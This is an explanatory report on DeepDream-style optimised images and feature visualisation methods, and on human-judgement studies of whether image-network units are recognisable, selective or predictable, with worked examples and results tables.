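# DeepDream-style images as tests of whether a network's units are recognisable: what they show and what they cannot

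## Background: units, DeepDream and the question put to human judges

DeepDream-style images are computed to make a chosen part of an image-recognition network respond strongly. The best known are the psychedelic scenes of dog faces and pagodas that Google published in 2015 and soon called DeepDream. To study how such networks work inside, researchers compute plainer images of this kind that strongly activate one small component, then ask people what they see in them. Researchers disagree about how much the answers reveal about the component, partly because they use similar names for several different properties.

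### Networks and their units

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and produces a score for each category on a fixed list. It consists of layers, each of which performs many simple calculations on the numbers from the layer before. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google blog post that introduced these pictures to the public, gave 10 to 30 layers as typical at the time. The calculations depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by a training algorithm, not by a programmer. During training, millions of labelled photographs are run through the network, and the algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the scores come closer to the labels.

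The photographs for most of the networks discussed here come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made it a standard. The competition's organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people labelled each one with one of 1,000 categories. The organisers chose categories that don't contain one another, so a list that includes "beagle" cannot also include "dog". Researchers who compare computed pictures with ordinary photographs call the photographs natural images, and usually take them from this collection.

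A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. In the standard design, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The output is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights and b the constant. The neuron's output for a given image is its activation.

Many layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions across the image. In the first layer of AlexNet, a network from 2012, each filter covers a square of 11 by 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time. Applying one filter at every position produces a channel. Each neuron in the channel responds to the same pattern at a different position, so the channel can respond to that pattern anywhere and has one activation per position. Researchers often average these activations to get a single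 number for the channel. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that the literature uses "unit" both for a channel of a convolutional layer and for a single neuron in a layer without convolution. This report uses the word in both senses.

Programmers choose what each unit in the last layer stands for before training begins. There is one unit for each of the 1,000 categories, and a formula called softmax turns the units' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When a photograph labelled "goldfish" comes up in training, the algorithm changes the weights to raise the goldfish unit's probability. We therefore know what that unit is for, but we can still ask which features of a picture raise its score.

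The layers in between, the hidden layers, have no such labels. Training changes a hidden unit's weights in whatever way improves the final scores, without tying the unit to a word. Mordvintsev and colleagues outlined a general trend in which early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to things as complex as whole buildings. Knowing this trend isn't enough to know what a particular unit responds to. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compare finding that out to the older work of physiologists who recorded from single cells in an animal's visual cortex while showing it patterns.

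A few networks recur in the experiments:

- AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced, has five convolutional layers, of which the last, conv5, has 256 channels. After it come fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 neurons each, and the output layer fc8, with 1,000. The letters "fc" stand for "fully connected": every neuron takes input from the whole layer before.
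- GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, is a 22-layer convolutional network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built for the 2014 ImageNet competition. Most work on optimised images has used it, and researchers tuned their methods to it.
- ResNet-50 is a 50-layer member of the family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed, in which groups of layers compute a correction to their input instead of a wholly new output.
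- Vision transformers, from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

Vision transformers now underlie the leading general-purpose vision models, so results from AlexNet or GoogLeNet may not carry over to current systems. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision transformers, using sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. These features are directions in a layer's activity. A second network finds them by learning to reconstruct that activity from a few active elements at a time.

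### DeepDream and the dumbbell

DeepDream began as a side project. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, adapted from a book on art made with computers, Alexander Mordvintsev was working in Google's Zurich office on a filter for spam and pornography in search results. Google let its engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects, and Mordvintsev had become preoccupied with what happens in a network's hidden layers. In the small hours of 18 May 2015, he wrote a program that kept a trained network's weights fixed and changed the image instead. When he tried it on a picture of a cat, it produced a creature with two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and doglike features all over its body. He posted some results on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly.

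Zimmermann and colleagues trace the idea behind DeepDream to Erhan and colleagues, who in 2009 proposed computing an image to maximise a unit's activation. Several groups had refined the technique before the June 2015 blog post by Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka made it famous. The post also contained an early example of such an image revealing something the network's builders had not intended.

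The three started from random noise and altered it gradually to raise a network's score for one category, while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. For "dumbbell", the result contained dumbbells, but each had a muscular arm attached. They suggested in the post that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The category was known in advance because this was an output unit. The image suggested which features of a photograph might raise the dumbbell score. Anyone could test this by comparing scores for dumbbells lying on a floor with scores for dumbbells in someone's hand, but the post includes no such test, and its explanation in terms of the training photographs is a guess. A hidden unit would be harder to identify because it has no label to compare the picture with. Someone who saw only the dumbbell picture might reasonably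 have named the unit "weightlifter" or "forearm".

### Whole layers and single units

Strictly speaking, DeepDream starts from an existing picture and targets a whole layer, so the dumbbell images are not DeepDream pictures. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream*, two weeks after the first post. A user supplied an image, chose which layers to enhance and set how many times to repeat the process. The program then altered the image to strengthen whatever the chosen layer already responded to in it. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each pass made it more birdlike and the layer responded more strongly on the next, until a detailed bird appeared.

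DeepDream favours what a layer's neurons already respond to in a picture because of the quantity it increases. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) gives this quantity as the squared activation of all the neurons in a layer. If a neuron has activation a, a slight change to the picture changes a² by about 2a times the change in a. A neuron whose activation is already 10 therefore has ten times the influence of an equally sensitive neuron at 1, and a neuron at zero has none.

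What appears in a DeepDream picture therefore depends on the starting picture, the layer and the training photographs, as well as on individual units. In the Google examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, while rocks and trees turned into buildings. Lower layers gave strokes and simple ornaments, and higher ones gave whole objects. Evans attributes the abundance of dogs to training on ImageNet, where a network must tell 120 breeds apart; networks trained on a collection of places produced arches and windows. A dog's face in a DeepDream picture is fair evidence that the layer as a whole responds to doglike features, but very poor evidence about any particular unit in that layer.

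To study one unit, researchers change which part of the network the image is optimised to activate. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert in the online journal *Distill*, lists the options: a neuron at a single position, a channel, a layer (which it calls the DeepDream objective) or an output category. It uses channels for most of its pictures. The search usually starts from random noise rather than a photograph. Some researchers instead search among the pictures that a generator can produce, where a generator is another network trained to make realistic images. In this report, an optimised image is any image computed to make a unit or a layer respond strongly, whatever the starting point.

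The main experiments with human judges used these relatives of DeepDream, not DeepDream itself. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used a generator to make 100 images for each of some 3,300 AlexNet units. They asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, to name it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, computed images for channels of GoogLeNet and asked people to use them to judge which of two new photographs strongly activates the channel. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this second task to nine networks. For the vision transformers among them, they used only photographs because they found no generally accepted way to make optimised images for that design. Colin and colleagues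 made optimised images for transformers but showed each one next to nine photographs and nine heatmaps marking where the feature responds, so their scores do not measure the effect of the optimised image alone.

### What a recognisable image might mean

Hidden units have no labels, so any name for one has to come from an observer, and an image that plainly looks like something readily suggests a name. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a post announcing follow-up work, looked back on the previous year's single-unit images and described neurons in the middle of the network as "detectors for all sorts of things", including buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. This description infers what a unit does from how its images look. If people recognise something in a unit's images, what does that show about the unit?

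The answer depends on which of four properties the question is about. Recognisability is how far people say that a unit's images show a familiar thing, and agree on what it is. Selectivity is how far the unit responds to one category and not to others, measured over many photographs. Predictability is how well people who have studied a unit's images can predict which new photographs will activate it. Use by the network is how much the unit's activation affects the network's output.

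A unit can be highly recognisable without being a good detector, as an invented example shows. Suppose that all of a unit's optimised images show something with a round body and a curved spout, and that nineteen out of twenty people write "teapot". Suppose also that, when we run ImageNet through the network, 900 of the 1,300 teapot photographs push the unit above a certain activation. So do 30,000 other photographs, of taps, trombones, watering cans and the necks of swans, because the unit responds to any smoothly curving tube. Only about 3 in 100 of the photographs that excite the unit show a teapot, so it is useless as a teapot detector.

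How well people could predict the unit's response would depend on what they had noticed. Everyone would pick correctly between a teapot and a lawn. If the choice were between a tap and a lawn, people who had noticed the spout would still be right, but those who had settled on "teapot" would have little to go on.

None of this shows whether the network uses the unit. In its 2018 post, Google acknowledged that the earlier pictures did not show how the neurons "actually connect to what the network does in practice". Easily understood units may even matter less to a network than the rest, a possibility that Morcos and colleagues raised in 2018 and Borowski and colleagues mention. If later layers give the teapot unit's output almost no weight, permanently setting that output to zero would leave almost every classification unchanged, including those of teapots.

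## How an optimised image is made, and what the method adds to it

A unit's image may look like a teapot or like coloured static, depending partly on the unit and partly on how researchers computed the image. If they change an image only to raise the unit's activation, the result usually looks like static. Researchers therefore add an image prior, which is anything that makes the result look more like a photograph. Priors range from a slight blur to a second network trained to generate images.

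### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Gale and colleagues write the goal as x* = argmax φ(x), where x is an image, φ(x) is the unit's activation for that image, and x* is the image with the highest activation. Nobody can find x* by trying every image, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The practical method is gradient ascent, which starts from one image and changes it in small steps to increase the activation.

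Each improvement uses the same calculation as training. When a network trains, a procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. To make an optimised image, researchers keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to work out how a small change in each colour value would alter the unit's activation. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient, ∂φ/∂x. The program then adds a multiple of the gradient to the image:

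x(t+1) = x(t) + η · ∂φ/∂x(t)

Here x(t) is the image after t steps and η is the step size. Suppose raising one pixel's red value by one level would increase the activation by 0.02, and raising its blue value by one level would reduce it by 0.01. With η = 10, the step adds 0.2 to the red value and subtracts 0.1 from the blue value. The program does this for all 150,528 numbers at once, then recalculates the gradient, because it changes as the image does.

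Some researchers start from an average of photographs instead of noise or a chosen picture. The starting image affects the result because gradient ascent leads to a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. If a unit outputs zero for the starting image and for every slightly altered version of it, the gradient is zero and the ascent cannot begin.

The search has no natural end either. Researchers normally stop it after a fixed number of steps; Gale and colleagues used 200. The finished image therefore depends on the starting point and the number of steps, and is only loosely the x* of the formula.

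### DeepDream's additions

DeepDream applies the same ascent to a whole layer, maximising the sum of squared activations described earlier. Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2022) published a full set of parameters in *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*. These psychologists wanted artificial hallucinations, so they showed 52 students panoramic nature videos in a headset, both unaltered and processed with DeepDream. They targeted inception_4d/pool, a fairly high layer of GoogLeNet, with three octaves, an octave scale of 1.8, 16 iterations, a jitter of 32 and a step size of 1.5.

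An octave is one of the sizes at which the program works on the picture. According to the DeepDream tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, working at a single size produces a noisy, low-resolution image whose patterns all appear at the same scale. The patterns share a scale because each neuron in a layer takes its input from a patch with a fixed width in pixels. To vary the scale, DeepDream shrinks the picture, runs the ascent, enlarges the result and runs the ascent again. The videos that Rastelli and colleagues used were 1,366 pixels high, so enlarging by a factor of 1.8 each time gives heights of about 422, 759 and 1,366 pixels. A dog's face that is 100 pixels wide at the smallest size ends up 324 pixels wide, with finer patterns added at the larger sizes.

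Jitter randomly shifts the picture before each step, by up to 32 pixels in each direction, and wraps whatever leaves one edge round to the opposite edge. The program then computes the gradient, changes the picture and moves it back. Some layers of GoogLeNet sample their input at intervals of several pixels, so a unit's response depends slightly on how a pattern lines up with that grid. Without jitter, gradient ascent can raise the activation through this alignment, covering the picture with a fine regular texture. Jitter varies the alignment, so a change builds up only if it raises the activation at many alignments.

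Google's original program uses a step size of 1.5, so each step changes the colour values by an average of 1.5 levels out of 255, however steep the gradient is. Settings like this affect the size and vividness of the creatures in a DeepDream picture, even though the network stays the same.

### Why unconstrained ascent gives noise

The plain method rarely produces objects because the ascent spreads tiny changes over the whole image, and nothing in φ(x) requires neighbouring pixels to change together, as they would if they belonged to the same object. For small changes, the rise in activation is roughly the sum, over all the colour values, of each value's sensitivity times its change. Suppose the average sensitivity is 0.001 per level. Changing one value by 100 levels raises the activation by about 0.1. Changing all 150,528 values by one level, each in its favourable direction, raises it by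 about 150, or 1,500 times as much, though a viewer would barely notice the change.

An optimised image can excite a unit strongly without looking like anything recognisable. Researchers call these fooling images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, link the fine patterns in such images to a known weakness of image-recognition networks, which often classify an image differently after a change too small for people to see. They note that the patterns are less common in networks trained to resist such changes.

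### Penalties, random changes and fixed magnitudes

One remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the solution is x* = argmax [φ(x) − λR(x)]. R(x) is high for images unlike photographs, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is very high for static and almost zero for a clear sky. Other researchers blur the image slightly after every step, which has a similar effect.

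Both remedies make shapes easier to see, but Fel and colleagues point out that they also suppress real detail, including edges. If a unit responds to wire mesh, a strong smoothness penalty will remove the mesh from its image. Someone who sees the resulting grey smear might conclude that the unit responds to nothing in particular. Some researchers use filters that smooth areas of similar colour but keep sharp boundaries. Others smooth the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still accumulate if it raises the activation over many steps.

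*Feature Visualization* does this by describing the image as a sum of regular waves of brightness and colour, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The method adjusts the waves instead of the pixels and boosts the broad ones, so each step changes large areas together. It also randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, and looks for one that activates the unit strongly on average across these versions. This produces clear pictures for GoogLeNet, but Fel and colleagues found that it fails for newer networks, however many random changes they added. They used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do.

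Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, prevents this directly. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. They chose this constraint because experiments on human vision had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The constraint also halves the number of values to search. The method needs only two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise.

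Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 174 people online, using output units from three networks. Participants looked at a unit's optimised images, then at two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. People who had seen MACO images chose correctly more often than people who had seen images made with the older wave-based method. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing none. How well people predicted a unit's response therefore depended on the prior used to make the images.

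Making images look more natural also lowered the activation. On another vision transformer, MACO images gave their output units an average score of about 5. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops, the score rose to 8.2, and when they removed the noise as well, it rose to 11.7, more than twice the original score. The images also became less similar to real photographs on two measures. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that if a network relies on a feature that photographs seldom show clearly, an image that reveals it may have to depart from the magnitudes that MACO fixes.

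### Searching among a generator's pictures

A much stronger prior is a generator, a network that produces an image from a list of numbers called a code. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced this approach. The method searches for a code y rather than an image, by maximising φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, where G(y) is the image the generator produces from the code and ‖y‖ is the code's overall size. Backpropagation runs from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code, while both networks' weights stay fixed. The search can therefore find only images that the generator can produce.

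The generator was trained using CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet and so much like the networks the generator would help to explain. It learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from CaffeNet's fc6 activations. Training rewarded it for matching the original pixels, for producing similar activity inside CaffeNet, and for producing images that a second network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classified as real. When researchers use this generator to study an fc6 unit in AlexNet, the code they search over is itself a set of fc6 activations.

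Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings by appearance, trying random combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. They reported "no correlation between the activation of a neuron and the recognizability of its visualization", so a clear picture is no sign that the unit responds strongly to it.

These pictures had little variety. For the output unit for the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, nearly every image was a close-up of a single plant against a green background, whatever the random start. The pictures resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most, while a random selection of cardoon photographs was far more varied. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, improved the variety with an update rule that has three terms:

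h(t+1) = h(t) + ε₁·[R(h(t)) − h(t)] + ε₂·∂log C(G(h(t)))/∂h(t) + noise of size ε₃

Here h is the code and C is the probability of the chosen category. For a hidden unit, the unit's activation replaces log C. The function R takes a code and returns a more typical one, so the ε₁ term moves the code towards those of ordinary photographs. In the version that gave the best pictures, R draws the image and feeds it back through AlexNet to get a new fc6 code. The ε₂ term raises the unit's response, and the noise is meant to vary the search so that it produces different pictures.

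The same rule describes simpler methods. If ε₁ and ε₃ are zero and the search changes pixels instead of a code, the rule becomes the plain gradient ascent that produces fooling images. Adding a penalty on the size of the pixel values corresponds to a small ε₁ and no noise.

Gale and colleagues used this method to make the images they showed to people. They set the initial learning rate to 1.0 and used the default values of 10⁻⁵ for realism (ε₁), 1 for activation (ε₂) and 10⁻¹⁷ for diversity (ε₃).

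The realism weight, ε₁, controls only how typical the code is, so its small value of 10⁻⁵ doesn't mean the prior has little effect. The generator produces the image at every step, so its biases would shape the result even if ε₁ were zero. A large ε₁ makes the images generic rather than specific to the chosen category. Networks usually store numbers to about seven significant digits, so adding the diversity noise, which has a size of 10⁻¹⁷, to a number near 1 leaves it unchanged. Most of the variety among a unit's 100 images probably comes from starting with different random codes.

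Generating many images for one unit can reveal responses that a single image might miss. Earlier researchers had labelled one conv5 unit in AlexNet a "face detector". When Nguyen and colleagues generated many images for it, they got human and dog faces, but also things that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house.

A generator can also make a unit look less recognisable than it should. In the paper that introduced the approach, Nguyen and colleagues found that their generator drew the faces of people and animals badly, so a unit that responded to faces would be harder to recognise from its image. Image quality also fell as the network under study became less like CaffeNet, from CaffeNet itself to GoogLeNet to ResNet-50. They suggested that the cause might be the greater depth of the latter two networks rather than their difference from CaffeNet. Either way, if people find ResNet's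 units harder to recognise in such images, that doesn't show that the units respond to less familiar things.

### Matching photographs instead of maximising

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) alter an image until it produces patterns of activity in the network's layers similar to those produced by a set of reference photographs. They do this instead of maximising the activation. For an output unit, the references are 50 random photographs of its category. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 small patches that activate it most, each from a different ImageNet photograph.

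The comparison ignores where the activity occurs. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 7 at four positions in the references, and 5, 7, 6 and 6 in the new image. VITAL sorts both lists and changes the image so that its sorted values move towards those of the references. An image that repeats one motif everywhere has too many high values, so the method removes most of the copies. For hidden units, it also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit's response. Without this weighting, the image for a unit that responds to animals' ears might be full of grass, because grass surrounds many of the animals in the reference photographs.

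VITAL's images thus depend very little on the unit itself. For an output unit, the standard version compares activity only in the layers before the unit, using photographs that people have labelled. If we replaced the goldfish unit's weights with random numbers, the method would still produce the same goldfish. Its category pictures are evidence of how the earlier layers respond to photographs of that category, but provide hardly any evidence about the unit. A hidden unit has more influence, since it determines which patches are chosen and the weighting.

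Even images optimised to maximise a hidden unit's activation may not activate it more than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues made images for 90 hidden units of ResNet-50 and compared their activations with those of the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. Judging by their scores, the optimised image activated the unit more than the photograph did in about 26% of pairings for MACO, 31% for the older wave-based method and 56% for VITAL.

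### Separating the unit from the prior

A recognisable image reflects both the unit and the prior. When the prior is a generator, Fel and colleagues consider it "impossible to disentangle" the two contributions, and Görgün and colleagues call this the main drawback of generators. That is true of a single picture, but we can learn more by comparing pictures of the same unit made with different priors, or pictures of different units made with the same prior.

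Görgün and colleagues used several methods to make images for the same units, the output units of ResNet-50. They gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to descriptions, and had it choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet categories for each. They also checked which category ResNet-50 itself assigned to each image. One of the methods, DeepInversion, raises the category's score while matching summary statistics of each layer's activity.

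| Images | ResNet-50 assigns the intended category | CLIP assigns the intended category |
|---|---|---|
| Older wave-based method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | (only correctly classified ones used) | 69.1% |

The share of images that CLIP recognised varied tenfold between methods, although the units were the same throughout. Some of this variation could be because ResNet-50 itself didn't put the weaker methods' images in the intended category. That can't explain the gap between DeepInversion and VITAL, since ResNet-50 put almost every image from both in the intended category. CLIP stands in for human viewers here, but a study with 58 people had a similar result. When they described images in their own words, their descriptions were much closer to the right category for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion,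 the other two methods tested.

Participants also preferred VITAL's images for hidden units, but that result is weaker evidence. They rated how well each image matched the patches that activate the unit most, and VITAL had built its images from patches of that kind.

In another experiment, Görgün and colleagues changed only the reference photographs, adding 20 from outside the category. The share of images that CLIP, a separate model, recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended category, so its classifications did not reflect the drop in recognisability.

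Nguyen and colleagues also kept the generator fixed and changed what the units had learned. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's design on 2,000 categories each, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. For one network they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They made images for the output units with the same generator, which had learned from normal photographs. Images for the normal categories often showed coherent objects in realistic colours, while those for the altered categories showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail.

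This is good evidence that a unit can override the generator's tendencies, but it covers only output units and very conspicuous alterations, and it relies on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures. A hidden unit that responds to a curved edge is a harder case. Almost any picture that contains the edge will activate the unit, so the unit has little influence over the rest of the picture, and the generator may make the edge part of a teapot.

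To measure how much the generator completes, researchers could make images for units in a trained network and in one with random weights, mix them, and ask people to name what they see without knowing which network each image came from. Any objects that people agreed on in the random units' images would have to come from the prior or from chance. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test when they made images at different stages of a network's training, and concluded that image quality indicated the network's accuracy "to some extent". This suggests that training contributes something, but it doesn't show how often an untrained unit would yield a nameable object.

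Gale and colleagues used the same generator as the prior for all the pictures they showed to people. If people recognise objects in one layer's images far more often than in another's, the generator alone can't explain the difference, although it may favour the kinds of things one layer responds to. The overall percentage of recognisable units is less secure, because a different prior could raise or lower it for every layer.

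### Choosing images as reweighting photographs

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put these methods into the same mathematical form. They start with p(x), the probability of each image among natural photographs, and s(x), the activation of the unit or feature under study. They explain the unit by choosing a new distribution, q(x), that favours images with high activation while staying as close as possible to p(x). They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if q includes images that have zero probability under p.

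Different ways of demanding high activation lead to different distributions. If every image must score above a threshold m, the closest q is p with everything at or below m removed and the remainder scaled up to total 1. This truncated distribution corresponds to the usual practice of showing a unit's top photographs. If only the average score must reach m, the solution is

q(x) = p(x)·exp(βs(x)) / Z

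where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger the higher the required average. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It keeps every photograph in play but multiplies its probability by a factor that grows rapidly with the score.

Maximisation with a penalty also fits this scheme. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x))·exp(s(x)). This is tilting with β = 1, except that exp(−λR(x)) replaces the true distribution of photographs. Using a smoothness penalty therefore amounts to assuming that smooth images are common, and the optimised image depends on that assumption as well as on the unit.

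To see how the results differ, suppose that 90% of photographs score 0 on some unit, 9% score 1 and 1% score 5, while a pattern that never occurs in photographs scores 50.

| Score | Share of photographs | Maximisation | Top 1% | Tilting, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The tilted figures come from multiplying 0.90 by e⁰, 0.09 by e¹ and 0.01 by e⁵, then dividing each product by their total. The products are 0.90, 0.245 and 1.484, and their total is 2.629. The pattern stays at zero because zero times any factor is zero.

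Zhou and colleagues argue that tilting avoids the problems of both maximisation and truncation. Maximisation returns an image unlike anything in the photographs. Truncation keeps only the photographs that score above a threshold. When high scores are rare, most of those photographs lie just above the threshold, so a small change in it can greatly alter which ones are kept. Tilting avoids this because its results change smoothly with β.

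In the invented case, about a third of the images from the tilted distribution at β = 1 have a score of zero, so someone looking for a common theme in them would be misled. Raising β to 2 brings the share of images scoring 5 above 99%, but tilting then gives almost the same images as the top 1%. Tilting also depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure. If the strange pattern had a probability of 10⁻²⁰ instead of exactly zero, its weight at β = 1 would be 10⁻²⁰ × e⁵⁰, or about 52, and it would make up 95% of the tilted distribution. The top 1% would hardly change.

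In practice, Zhou and colleagues replace p(x) with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a realistic image remains. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for the model's current estimate of the finished image, then nudges the image in that direction. This needs many steps and a lot of memory, so it is slower than ordinary optimisation.

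They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a recent vision model from Meta trained on images without category labels. They studied features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. For 100 randomly chosen features that activated strongly, they compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model draw activating images. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations, which averaged between 15.3 and 16.5. On one automated measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On another, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer both scored about 6.8, and MACO scored 4.5.

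Four people and two language models then saw sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, and the language models also rated EnergyDPS highest. Since the features were the same and the activations nearly so, the roughly one-point advantage came from the method. The raters did not judge the features' top photographs, so the study does not show whether EnergyDPS images are clearer than those photographs.

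Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on photographs may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural. In one test, they also optimised the image to match a fixed text description, using CLIP to measure the match, and gave this goal more weight in each of four images. The added goal changed the pictures into something quite different, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18.

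## Asking people whether they see an object, and whether the unit detects it

Studies that compare ways of making images usually keep the units the same, but Gale and colleagues used one method and varied the units. They asked how many units in a network yield images in which people see an object. They also recorded how units in the same network respond to hundreds of thousands of photographs, to find out whether units that yield recognisable images tend to be selective.

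### The task and the answers

Gale and colleagues tested units in AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and arranged each unit's 100 generated images in a ten-by-ten panel. The 3,299 panels covered every channel in conv5, a random half of the neurons in fc6, and all the output units in fc8 except five omitted by mistake. They divided the panels into 64 lists, each with four panels from conv5, 32 from fc6 and 15 or 16 from fc8. Five people judged each of 51 lists, and six people judged each of the other 13, giving about 17,000 judgements.

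Paid volunteers said whether the images in each panel had an object, an animal or a place in common. If so, they named it in simple terms, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". They first saw example panels whose images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, and learned that the right answer for these was "no". They also practised on six panels of 20 images.

For the units where at least 80% of raters had said "yes", the researchers then read the names to check whether people agreed with one another and whether the names fitted the ImageNet category of the photograph that activated the unit most. They also compared the names with the category that scored highest on a selectivity index, defined below. They matched answers generously, counting "beer", "glass" and "drink" as the same answer.

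| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| *Among those units:* | | | |
| People's names agree with one another | 89.5% | 80.4% | 96.5% |
| Names match the most activating photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Names match the category highest on the index | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

Eleven of the 256 conv5 channels and about 63 of the 2,048 fc6 neurons passed the 80% rule. When people saw an object in a hidden unit's images, they mostly agreed on what it was, but it usually wasn't the object in the photograph that most activated the unit. Only about four conv5 channels and 15 fc6 neurons had images in which people recognised an object and named it as that photograph's category.

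The object people see in a unit's images can differ from the category the unit responds to most selectively. Everyone saw an object in the images for conv5.183, one of the recognised channels, and they named it "dogs". The photograph that activated the channel most showed a flat-coated retriever, which fits, but the category with the highest selectivity index was "monitor". For the neuron fc6.319, people wrote "green peppers" or "apples", and the most activating photograph and the category with the highest selectivity index were both Granny Smith apples.

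These matches are a rough test of whether people named the right thing, because one photograph is a small sample of what a unit responds to, and ImageNet's categories make some answers easier to match than others. The answer "dog" fits any of 120 breeds. ImageNet has no category for faces, so a channel that responded to human faces would count as a mismatch even if everyone said its images showed faces.

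### What a "no" could mean

The figures for hidden units are low partly because of what people were asked. The instructions required a "no" for a channel whose images all show stripes, even though such a channel is easy to recognise and describe. The 4.3% is therefore the share of conv5 channels whose images people recognised as objects, animals or places, and it excludes channels whose images made sense to them in other ways. A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, would also tend to get a "no" if its 100 images were divided between dogs and cars.

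Every output unit is trained to respond to a particular category, yet 41% of them failed the 80% rule, and for one, fc8.865, every rater said that the images showed no object. So a "no" is weak evidence that a unit isn't selective. The output units still passed far more often than the hidden ones, but they had an advantage, because ImageNet's categories are mostly the kinds of things raters were asked about. A hidden unit could be just as selective for a texture and have no chance of passing.

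The 80% rule is also coarse when only five people judge a panel. Suppose each rater says "yes" to 21% of panels at random. The chance that at least four out of five say "yes" to a given panel is

5 × 0.21⁴ × 0.79 + 0.21⁵ ≈ 0.008

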